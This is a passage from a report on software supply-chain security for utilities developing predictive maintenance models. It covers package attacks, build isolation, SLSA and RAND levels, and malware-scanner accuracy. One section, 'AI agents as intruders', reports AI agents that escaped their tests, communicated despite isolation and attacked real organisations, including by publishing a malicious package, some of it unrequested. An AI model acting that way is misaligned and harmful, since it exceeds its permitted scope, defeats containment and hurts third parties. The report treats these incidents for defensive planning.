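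Three security companies caught the malicious versions. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) doesn't identify how the attacker gained access. The second upload shows that removing a bad package is not enough while the attacker can still publish. The malware took stored passwords and also tried to request new access tokens from cloud services, so the attacker might still have a working token after a victim changed every password.

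Little is known about who carried out most of these attacks, but Amazon attributes a surge in attacks on open-source software to a North Korean group (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

### AI agents as intruders

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability when they broke out of the test and attacked the site from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

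METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The missing control was effective isolation of the agents from one another and from the internet.

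Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems. Many human attackers have used the same route, but the people running this test had not intended to attack anyone.

The UK AI Security Institute has seen agents attempt this kind of attack too. In one run, a software maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. In separate tests that The Next Web reported in September, the Institute ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment with some of its safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. These simulated results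 can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

### Which entry routes recur

| Entry route | Incident | How long it lasted | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same package name on a public index | PyTorch, December 2022 | About 5 days | Reserved package name |
| Build cache, then an old token | Ultralytics, December 2024 | 12 hours and 1 hour for the first two versions | Clean cache; removal of unused tokens |
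| Flaw in an automatic check | Nx, August 2025 | 4 hours | Limited pipeline permissions; separate approval to publish |
| Compromised security scanner | LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Pinned scanner; publishing credentials kept apart |
| Stolen developer accounts | LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 34 minutes in Docker images | Approval that a stolen token can't give |
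| Unclear, possibly stolen credentials | Tensorlake, October 2026 | About 11 minutes to detection | Unclear |
| Unclear | Microsoft, November 2026 | 31 minutes and 8 minutes | Prompt removal of the attacker's access |
| AI agents escaping a test | Hugging Face, July 2026 | 3 days | Isolation of the agents |

Stolen credentials are the most common factor. Attackers used them against Ultralytics and Nx and in both attacks on LiteLLM. In all four cases, the attackers also exploited a build pipeline, either to obtain a token or to publish the malicious version. Only the PyTorch attack relied on a copied name.

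Where reports say who first detected an attack, it was rarely the victim's own security checks. Outsiders first noticed the malicious Nx, Tensorlake and Microsoft packages and the first LiteLLM attack. Most of the malicious versions disappeared within hours, so developers who waited a few days before installing a new release would have avoided them.

These incidents may not be typical, because they are the ones that people discovered and wrote about. Popular packages have many users who can notice something odd. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March, but a package that only a few utilities use would have far fewer people to notice a problem.

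### How far the lessons apply to utilities

Most of the identified victims were software or AI companies, and many were individual developers. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) mentions a risk of unauthorised access "across critical industries", but that phrase comes from an AI-generated summary and is not evidence that anyone broke into a utility.

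The lessons apply most directly to the office and cloud systems where a utility develops its models. A team building the generator model would probably use Python and download packages from PyPI, like other developers. Malware on a developer's machine could copy the keys to the historian or to the stored model files. The attacker would also need to understand the plant well enough to make a useful change.

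The control network is harder to reach this way. Its computers often have no direct internet connection, and a system that installs packages only a few times a year is unlikely to do so during the two hours when a malicious version is available. A utility that installed the latest LiteLLM once a week at a random time would have had about a 1.5% chance of installing the malicious version in March. An automated system that installed the latest version every hour would have installed the malware at least twice.

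A utility's suppliers may well rebuild their software many times a day. A vendor that rebuilds its forecasting product this often could pick up a malicious package and pass it on in a signed update, which the utility would have every reason to trust. The utility's slow updating then becomes a disadvantage, because the tampered product could remain in the plant long after the public index has removed the malicious package.

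Utilities may also be slower to respond. The October attacker was testing stolen keys within five hours, so an operator that reads security warnings the next morning would be too late to prevent their first use. Keys are harder to change quickly if they connect to equipment that can't stop without a planned outage.

The agent incidents matter to any utility that runs AI agents or hires a company to test its defences with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both believed their tests were contained. A utility has less experience with AI agents than either company, and a test that escaped into its control network could do more than steal data.

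## How is a secure development environment built?

In several of the attacks above, one stolen token or one compromised tool was enough, because the code, the build tools and the credentials for publishing were all in the same place. A secure development environment keeps these apart, so an attacker who reaches one still has to find a way to the next. Each measure below blocks only some attacks and requires time or money from the developers.

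### Development, test and production

Developers write code and train trial versions of a model in the development environment. They check finished versions in a test environment and run the approved one in production. Each environment has its own machines, accounts and storage, and no development account can change anything in production. Malware on a developer's laptop therefore can't reach the production model directly, but a harmful change can still get there in a version that passes its tests.

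Plant data has to travel in the opposite direction. For the one-way transfers described earlier, CISA recommends audited staging buffers, temporary stores where the operator can check what passes through. The historian could send a copy of the generator's readings to a buffer each night, and the training machine would collect it there. Someone who broke into the training machine could corrupt the copy but not the original, so the operator could find the changes by comparing the two.

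Using separate environments requires extra equipment and slows releases. A fix that once took ten minutes on the production server might take a day when it has to pass through two other environments first.

### Build machines that last for one build

A build machine turns source code into the software that people install. If the same machine runs for months, malware can persist on it and alter every release. This happened at the software company SolarWinds, where an attacker's implant added malicious behaviour during each build. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for preventing software tampering, cites this case as an example.

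The alternative is a platform that starts a clean machine for each build and deletes it afterwards. An attacker then has to break in again for each build or tamper with the image from which all the machines start. The new machine also shouldn't inherit cached files, because attackers used those to get into Ultralytics.

Without a cache, every build has to download its packages again. If this adds five minutes and a team runs 40 builds a day, that is 200 more minutes of machine time a day. Training is harder to run on machines that are deleted after each job. A small predictive model may train in an hour on such a machine, but a large language model trains for weeks, and the operator has to save its progress along the way.

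### A store of approved packages

Developers can install packages from an internal store instead of PyPI. Someone approves each version before it enters the store, and the project's files list the exact version and its hash, a short value computed from the package's contents. The installer rejects any file with a different hash.

Such a store would have protected developers from the fake torchtriton package in December 2022, provided it didn't automatically copy new packages from PyPI. Version pinning has to cover the tools in the build pipeline too, such as the scanner that exposed LiteLLM's credentials in March 2026.

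The main drawback is the labour. If a project's packages produce 15 updates a week and each takes 20 minutes to check, someone spends five hours a week on approvals. If someone approves a malicious version, the store keeps supplying it even after PyPI has removed it, so the store's administrators have to follow security warnings and delete packages themselves.

### Secrets and outgoing traffic

Developers sometimes write passwords and keys into their scripts, where anyone who copies the code can get them. A secrets manager, a protected service that stores credentials, can instead issue a key that works for one task and expires after 15 minutes. The leftover token that let attackers back into Ultralytics would have been useless if it had expired this way. Malware can still use a key before it expires, so the step that scans the code shouldn't be able to request the key that publishes it. The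 drawbacks are that all software builds stop if the secrets manager fails, and that older industrial equipment may accept only a fixed password.

Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder for malware to send out stolen data. A firewall blocks all connections from the build and training machines except connections to addresses on a short list. The list has to be chosen carefully, because the Nx malware posted its victims' secrets on a public code-hosting site that many development teams would have to allow. Developers have to wait for approval whenever a legitimate tool needs a new address.

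An organisation can also cap the speed of outgoing data, but this protects large models much better than small ones. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to copy a one-terabyte language model but less than seven minutes to copy a 50-megabyte generator model.

### A second person for every change

A code repository can be set to block any change until someone other than its author has approved it. SLSA gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with access to the code redirected cryptocurrency to their own account, a change that a second reviewer could have caught. For a model, the rule should cover the alarm threshold, the scripts that clean the data and the instructions for the build pipeline, as well as the main program.

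Reviewing thirty changes a week at 20 minutes each takes ten hours. Reviewers in a hurry may approve long changes without reading them closely, and coding agents make this worse by producing code faster than people can check it. The October attack on LiteLLM showed that requiring two approvals gives little protection if one attacker holds both approvers' tokens.

### Training in isolation

The simplest form of isolation is an offline training machine in a locked room. This keeps out remote attackers, but the operator has to buy and maintain the machine and can't rent extra computing power when a job is urgent.

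Confidential computing offers some protection on rented machines. It keeps data and weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area of the processor, which even the machine's administrator can't read, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can't simply copy the weights. It doesn't protect against poisoned data, which the protected area processes like any other data.

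RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not yet ready for production. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps in the available AI chips. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area in a separate processor, and commercial designs generally don't account for physical attacks. An attacker might also leak data by combining operations that the system permits individually. New hardware features take years to develop, so a buyer can't fix these gaps quickly at any price.

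### Test rigs for operational technology

A model that passes every software test can still cause problems in a plant, for example by responding too slowly or by sending values in a format that an old controller misreads. CISA advises operators to begin testing on dedicated equipment, where simple simulations allow fast, repeated trials. Later tests should be more realistic and include hardware in the loop, in which a real controller exchanges signals with a simulated plant. The model should enter production only after enough of this testing, and testing should continue there.

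A rig for the generator model could replay data from the weeks before a bearing failure, cut the connection halfway through and check that the controller keeps working. It could also check that maintenance returns to fixed intervals when the model stops responding. Simulated controllers make testing faster when physical effects don't matter. A realistic rig needs a spare controller of each type in the plant, and a 15-year-old type may be hard to buy.

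CISA also wants operators to avoid exposing production data in test systems. Process readings and network diagrams can help an attacker plan, and test systems often have more users and weaker protection than the plant. This rule is hard to follow in machine learning because the generator model has to learn from real readings. One solution is to protect the training machine as strictly as production and give the test rig only synthetic readings. Operators can then do the final check on real data in production, running the model for a few months before anyone acts on its advice.

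### The SLSA build levels

SLSA gives buyers and developers a common way to describe how well a build resists tampering. SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels, which it abbreviates as L0 to L3:

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A provenance record showing how the package was built | Honest mistakes; an attacker can easily forge the record |
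| L2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened platform that keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build, including by insiders or with stolen credentials |

A project can usually reach L1 without changing how it works, and L2 by moving its builds to a suitable hosted platform. L3 tends to require major changes to the platform itself, made by its owner rather than by each project that uses it.

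L3 isolation is meant to prevent cache tampering like that in the Ultralytics attack. It would not have stopped LiteLLM's October release, because the attacker changed the pipeline's instructions and then let the pipeline run normally. At every level, a provenance record helps only if somebody compares it with the expected source.

Version 1.0 of SLSA dropped its requirements for source code to concentrate on builds. Version 1.2 brings them back in a separate Source Track. The track's second level covers the history of changes, and its third requires continuous enforcement of technical controls. The SLSA community is now drafting more tracks. According to SLSA's *current activities*, a Build Environment track would detect tampering with build machines and their starting images, which short-lived machines alone can't do. The working draft also contains a track for dependencies.

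That last addition would fill a notable gap, because a product's SLSA level doesn't currently cover its dependencies. A forecasting program built at L3 can contain packages built at L0. SLSA also doesn't assess code quality, and it offers little protection from a malicious producer. For a model file, an L3 record could show which pipeline made it and from which inputs, but it would list poisoned training data as an ordinary input.

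### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report covers how a developer of leading AI models could stop someone from stealing the weights. It sorts attackers into levels by skill and resources and describes a set of measures for each level. Each set includes the measures for the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, least privilege, reasonably frequent updates |
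| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, secure software development, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, SLSA Level 3 for all software, four layers |
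| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, highly restricted suppliers, eight layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also stressed that its security levels are neither a full standard nor a way to prove compliance.

The levels cover theft but not tampering, so a utility has to use them with care. An altered model is a greater danger to the generator's operator than a stolen one. Many of the measures help prevent both, since an attacker who can't log in to the training server can neither copy nor change the weights. Others, such as the cap on outgoing data, do little for a small model. None of the levels covers whether the training data is sound.

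Two later projects build on the report. One, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), applies the same approach to the techniques behind AI systems, which are harder to protect because someone can reveal them in a short conversation. It identifies 44 kinds of attack and proposes five more levels. RAND describes this framework as a way to assess protection, without prescribing how much an organisation needs. The framework matters little to a utility that uses well-known methods.

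The other successor is a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published as version 0.1 in March 2026. It is broader than RAND's report because it covers the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, and it includes attacks through poisoned data. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The standard calls for an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network, containing "weight enclaves" that run only signed and tested code. Outside data must first go through automated screening and human review in a separate area. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

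They aim to let leading AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so they start with the measures that take longest, such as buildings and chips. Few utilities could afford any of these measures, but a utility may one day benefit indirectly by renting a language model from a company that follows the standard.

### NIST's guidance for AI developers

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is a general list of practices for writing software securely, and RAND includes compliance with it at SL2. In 2024, NIST added a supplement for AI, Special Publication 800-218A. In it, NIST tells developers to protect training data and weights from unauthorised access and changes, and to check the data for signs of poisoning before they use it, but mostly leaves the method to them. The supplement formally covers only generative AI and large general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to the generator model,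 although the same practices make sense there.

NIST (2025) hopes to link these practices to SP 800-53, its much larger catalogue of security controls, if it has the resources. It is also writing overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to a particular use. An outline from NIST (2026) covers predictive AI, and its first example is a model that uses sensor data to predict equipment failures. The outline proposes controls that include separate test environments, limits on data leaving the network, provenance and failsafe procedures, but explains only some in detail.

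In NIST's example, the model's predictions automatically trigger work orders, and the model is later updated with records of which repairs were needed. This saves labour but gives an attacker another way to manipulate the model, since a false repair record could be included in the next update. The outline also assumes that the organisation already has a working security programme and controls suited to moderate risk. A small utility may have neither, and a failure at a large power station could do more than moderate harm.

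NIST planned to publish this overlay and an introductory volume for comment by the end of June 2026. As of 20 October, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST had retitled the page because a September executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Further volumes should cover generative AI, agents and AI developers, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027.

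*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, has a wider scope. It helps organisations set priorities for securing AI, using it for defence and resisting attacks that use it. Once the overlays exist, they will be more useful to an engineer who has to configure a build machine.

### The generator model at a utility and at a vendor

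A small utility with one developer needs every measure described above, and so does a large vendor that sells a similar generator model to 300 utilities, but the measures take different forms.

| Measure | Small utility | Large vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | A training machine, a small test rig and a production server | Separate networks, with a rig for each type of controller it supports |
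| Builds | A hosted platform at SLSA Build L2 | A hardened platform at Build L3 |
| Packages | A small store with monthly updates | A larger store with daily updates |
| Secrets | A commercial secrets manager | Separate short-lived keys for each build step |
| Outgoing traffic | Training machine connects only to the package store and the staging buffer | Approved list for each network, with alerts on blocked connections |
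| Review | A maintenance engineer or outside contractor | A second developer, plus a security specialist for pipeline changes |
| Training | A machine with no internet connection | An isolated group of servers; confidential computing for rented ones |
| Rough RAND level | SL2 | SL3 |

Review is the hardest item for the utility because its only developer can't approve their own work. A maintenance engineer may not read Python well, but could still ask why a new line discards all vibration readings above a certain value. The utility should spend money on that second reader and the test rig before it considers confidential computing.

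The vendor needs stronger protection because one malicious release could reach all 300 customers, but it can also spread the cost among them. If hardened builds, reviewers and test rigs cost it $900,000 a year, each customer's share is $3,000. A utility that employed its own security engineer half-time, at a full-time cost of $160,000 a year, would pay $80,000. Buying the model is therefore likely to be cheaper and may well be safer, as long as the vendor puts these protections in place.

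A utility can use its contract with an AI vendor to find out how the product was built. SLSA suggests that buyers require a particular SLSA level or a third-party audit. CISA recommends asking how the vendor has built AI into the product, where it hosts the model, whether the product works without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and whether the operator can switch the AI features off. The contract should also require the vendor to report any sign that the model gives improper advice. The utility still needs its own test rig, because the vendor's rig won't match its plant exactly.

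### How much isolation is worth its cost?

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most about measures that would slow research. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. They were similarly divided over limits on outgoing data. RAND suggests restricted software interfaces as a partial solution because they let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them freely.

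The case for strict isolation is that ordinary defences fail against the strongest attackers. RAND considered it infeasible to use standard products to protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A physical limit on outgoing data also keeps working after other defences fail.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would make research much harder. It requires each weight enclave to fit in one building and large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to stop doing so, or exchange updates once a day by courier. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether encrypted network links could be safe enough, and have asked for evidence that might change the requirement.

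Isolation also slows patching, because someone has to check each update and carry it in. RAND's measures are in tension here, since those for SL3 include very frequent updates and those for SL5 include a completely isolated network. Long delays are dangerous. RAND notes that the SamSam ransomware was still exploiting flaws from 2010–2012 in attacks between 2015 and 2018. Short delays can be useful, however, because most of the malicious packages described earlier disappeared within hours. A sensible rule would be to hold ordinary releases for about a week and let urgent security fixes through after a quick check. Isolation makes some of those fixes less urgent, because attackers can't reach a disconnected machine over the internet, but a flaw in the software that opens incoming files remains just as serious.

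Most of this dispute concerns companies that train new models all the time. A utility that retrains its generator model four times a year can use a machine with no internet connection, install the waiting updates before each run and lose perhaps only a day every quarter. The machine would go three months without patches, but it can stay switched off for nearly all of that time. A vendor that releases software every day can't work this way, and would do better to isolate training and signing while its developers write code on connected machines.

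## Can malicious source code and software packages be caught before they run?

Screening can catch most malicious packages, but it also flags harmless ones, and a patient attacker can get past it. Harmful and harmless programs are hard to tell apart because they use the same functions. For example, a backup tool and a password-stealing program both read files and send them to a server. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the gap between capability (what code can do) and intent (what its author wants it to do).

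### Six ways to screen a package

Someone reading the code can question why a charting package needs to open a network connection, but few people have time to check every package this way. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) reports that one collection of 9,127 harmless Python packages had a median length of 288 lines but a mean of more than 134,000. When Guo and colleagues built their test collection, software had already marked the suspicious lines, but experts still spent 287 hours checking 7,787 packages that other sources had listed as malicious, and rejected 1,367 of them.

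Matching against known malware is much quicker. The scanner compares each file with fingerprints of known malicious files. This works against attackers who publish the same code under dozens of package names, which is common, but it can't recognise new malware. In *MalTool* (2026), VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, missed nearly all the newly written malicious tools for AI agents.

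Static analysis can find new malware because it looks for suspicious patterns. The simplest scanners search for risky commands. Better ones, such as GuardDog, trace whether data from a sensitive source like a password file reaches an outgoing connection. Attackers can hide from these scanners by having the program assemble its harmful commands while it runs. In Guo and colleagues' test, GuardDog caught only 7% of the packages that did this. Some malware also has no harmful program code to analyse. In 21% of the malicious packages, the whole attack was a command that npm runs automatically from the installation settings.

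Dynamic analysis is less hampered by disguised code because it shows the files a program opens, the other programs it starts and the connections it attempts. But it records only what happens during the test, and malware can stay inactive until a certain date or until it detects a particular company's network. The fake torchtriton package of 2022 stole data only when a program loaded it, so a test that only installed it would have found nothing.

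Checks on the publisher and history look for a new account, a sudden change of maintainer, a missing provenance record or a release that doesn't match the public source code, without analyzing what the code does. They fail when the attacker publishes through the project's real accounts and pipeline, as in the second attack on LiteLLM. An early tool of this kind, *Anomalicious* (2021), flagged unusual code changes and found the malicious change in 8 of 15 compromised projects.

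A language model can compare what a package's code does with what the package is supposed to do, so it is the closest substitute for a human reviewer. It can read a package in minutes, but its answer depends heavily on its instructions and on what else it is given to compare the code with. Text in the package can also manipulate the model through prompt injection.

### How well scanners perform

Guo and colleagues ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. Their published figures give these rates for seven of the tools:

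| Tool | How it works | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSSGadget | Static search for risky patterns | 91.6% | 79% |
| GuardDog | Static rules, including data tracing | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Static data tracing with strict rules | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| Packj, trace mode | Runs the package and records its behaviour | 95.5% | 64% |
| ProfMal | Machine learning on static and dynamic results | 77.5% | 1.7% |
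| SocketAI | Language model that questions its own judgement | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | Language model that compares code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |

OSSGadget and Packj caught almost all the malicious packages but also flagged most of the harmless ones. GENIE flagged few harmless packages but missed much of the malware. One of its rules flags a package only if it collects at least three kinds of system data and sends them all to the same place, so that rule misses malware that steals just one kind.

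IntelGuard caught more than twice as much malicious code as SocketAI, though both used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. IntelGuard gives the model examples from a library built from more than 8,000 threat reports. SocketAI tells the model to challenge its first verdict, which often led it to overturn a correct one. Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial product may do better.

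Scanners based on machine learning also become less accurate as malware changes. ProfMal detected 90% of the malware published in 2021 but only 66% of that from 2023, which was simpler and looked more like ordinary code. GuardDog recovered from a similar drop because its developers could update its rules. The test may favour GuardDog and OSSGadget because the experts used those two tools to locate suspicious code when deciding which packages to include.

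In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tested a machine-learning scanner on Python packages. On a standard research collection, it detected 95% of the malware with a false-alarm rate of 1%. On 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days, its detection rate fell to 69%, and only 17% of its alarms were real. The true detection rate may be even lower, because the study counted malware as harmless if neither the scanner nor anyone else had reported it.

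Disguise had a larger effect. When Montaruli and colleagues rewrote the malicious packages to hide commands and addresses, the scanner's detection rate dropped from 95% to 24%. Training it on disguised examples raised the rate to 87%, but the test used the same kinds of disguise as the training. GuardDog, limited to 1% false alarms, caught less than 7% of the undisguised Python malware, so its 90% on npm packages is a poor guide to how it would perform on Python packages.

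Ryan and colleagues tested 13 language models on 103 small Python files, 10 of them malicious. The models usually caught most of the malware, but in 51% of the combinations of model, instructions and settings, more than half of the alarms were false. Gemma 4 made no mistakes when given a plain request, but its F1 score fell from 1 to 0.15 when the instructions told it to explore several lines of reasoning. GPT-4.1 was almost perfect throughout, although a test with only 10 malicious files is weak evidence.

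In a larger test, the models had to identify what made each of 370 malicious packages harmful. They missed 77% of the cases in which code ran only under certain conditions, and 88% of the harmless-looking features used as decoys. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to select packages for human review. Neither they nor Guo and colleagues tested the leading models of late 2026, which may well be better.

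### Why most alarms are false

Almost half of the packages in Guo and colleagues' test were malicious. Malware is much rarer on a public index, so a scanner's precision is far lower there. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 packages are malicious, and a scanner detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would catch 95 malicious packages and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be real.

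Checking each alarm for one minute would take 168 hours, but Montaruli and colleagues report that PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for this work. PyPI began a malware-scanning trial in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms. Screening new releases is somewhat easier than in the example, since about 1 in 350 releases in the 80-day test was malicious.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rates and examines only the packages that the first check flagged, it will correctly flag about 90 of the 95 malicious packages (95%) and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones (1%).

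| Checks that must all raise an alarm | Malicious packages caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

Real scanners are less independent than this. If GuardDog and IntelGuard made mistakes independently, they would both have wrongly flagged about three of the harmless packages in Guo and colleagues' test. Instead, they both wrongly flagged about 29. At those rates, the pair would raise about 4,000 shared false alarms among the million packages, and only 2% of their shared alarms would be real, which is still better than 0.6% for IntelGuard alone.

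Both tools examine the package's contents, so both can wrongly flag an unusual but legitimate package. For example, many legitimate build tools run scripts during installation, as malware does. Checking the publisher's history would probably add more than another code scanner, because it uses different evidence.

Raising an alarm when *either* check flags a package catches more malware but also brings in the false alarms from both. Combining GuardDog with Packj's static mode this way caught 665 more malicious packages and wrongly flagged 6,015 more harmless ones.

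An organisation can also adjust how sensitive its scanner is. Montaruli and colleagues tested an improved version of theirs on 37 days of PyPI releases, which included 216 known malicious ones:

| Highest false-alarm rate allowed | Malicious releases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |

Only the strictest setting is practical for PyPI, and it misses more than half of the malware. A company can use the most sensitive setting because it has far fewer packages to check. Montaruli and colleagues tested this at a multinational that used 584 Python packages. These had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days, and the scanner raised 46 false alarms, or just over one a day. No attack occurred during that time, so the trial could not measure how much malware the scanner would catch.

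At the same rate, a team that receives 15 updates a week would get one false alarm about every two weeks. Nearly all its alarms would still be false, but the team could investigate every one.

### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In early 2024, one of the project's own maintainers added a backdoor. In ordinary software, this means a hidden way into a computer. It let the attacker run commands on a server through SSH, the usual program for remote logins, without logging in, as Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*.

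*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) describes how the attacker earned the position through a long record of contributions and code reviews, alongside a campaign in 2022 for the project to take on more maintainers. The attacker then moved the project to GitHub, which gave them control of its account, and gradually took over announcements and contact with users.

The first malicious change came on 22 January 2024, and the compromised version 5.6.0 followed on 24 February. Most of the harmful code was in two compressed files that looked like test data. Altered build scripts extracted it and added it to the finished library. One part of the backdoor existed only in the downloadable release archives. Anyone who inspected the public repository would have noticed nothing wrong, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

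A software developer, not a scanner, found the backdoor in xz. Andres Freund noticed that SSH logins on his test systems were using too much processor time, and he had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory mistakes in running programs. He traced both problems to xz and published his findings on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). The attacker had already released a second version with changes that dealt with the Valgrind errors. Freund judged that the maintainer was either directly involved or had suffered a severe break-in, and thought the break-in less likely (quoted in a reply by Delalande, 2024).

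Most of the screening methods would have missed this attack. The code matched no known malware, and its publisher had a good reputation. The bad version was public for 34 days, so waiting a week before installing it would not have helped. Comparing the release archive with the public source code had the best chance of exposing the attack, although archives often contain extra build files for legitimate reasons. Dynamic analysis could have revealed the slow logins, but only if somebody had tested SSH with a compression library installed.

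Language models can detect this backdoor in hindsight. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) gave two models the compiled library from before and after the attack. GPT-5 correctly called the changes malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged them benign when it worked from its own summary, but malicious when it worked from GPT-5's. Both models came out more than a year after the backdoor was discovered, so their training data may have included descriptions of the attack.

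### Careless code and code written by AI

Malicious code is written to do harm, while careless code contains a mistake that someone else can exploit. Suppose the generator project has a script that unpacks archives of sensor readings. It works with ordinary archives, but a specially made one can cause it to write files outside the intended folder and overwrite the model's alarm threshold. A malware scanner would probably pass this script because the script doesn't steal or destroy anything. Finding the mistake requires a vulnerability scanner or a test that attacks the program. An insider could also add the same flaw on purpose, and reviewers couldn't tell from the code alone whether it was deliberate.

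AI coding agents make many such mistakes. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents on 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether each program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. Between 74% and 91% of the programs worked, depending on the agent. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25% of tasks.

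Wu and colleagues chose tasks in which a serious mistake was possible and favoured difficult ones, so their result doesn't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. The developers of the original projects had also made the same mistakes. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a survey of more ordinary code, 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools, in which 12.1% of the Python files had at least one recognised weakness. That figure is probably too low, since scanners find only the weaknesses they have rules for. Neither figure shows whether people would have done better on the same work.

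At a utility, the person who asked for the code usually checks only whether it works. Stating the security requirements in the request may help, but Wu and colleagues did not test this. Someone still has to test the code with hostile input.

### Package names that AI invents

Coding models sometimes recommend installing a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails, but an attacker can find out which nonexistent names the models tend to generate, register one and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

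Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 named packages that do not exist. He checked every package name in almost 200,000 answers to programming questions against PyPI and npm. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages did not exist when the models answered. A 2024 study with the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the open models have caught up, but the best models have barely improved.

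The models invented package names more often for Python than for JavaScript. Between 4% and 6% of the answers to Python questions contained at least one invented name. All five models invented the same 104 names, which makes those names attractive to an attacker.

Actual attacks seem to be rare. Only about 1% of the invented names had been registered six months later, and most of the registered packages were not known to be malicious. However, at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, and someone registered another with malware after Churilov collected his answers.

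*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a much higher rate for models that run on a developer's own computer. Its classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names, or 22%. Half of these did not exist. The rest were on PyPI but looked suspicious, and some may have been simple mix-ups. For example, programmers write "skimage" in their code to use a real package called scikit-image. Churilov removed such cases from his count. The mistake can still be dangerous, because the installer fetches whatever somebody has registered under that name.

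An internal store of approved packages prevents most of this risk, since a package name invented by an AI model won't be in it. The risk returns when a developer asks to add that package and the approver assumes the model got the name right.

### Screening one update to the generator model

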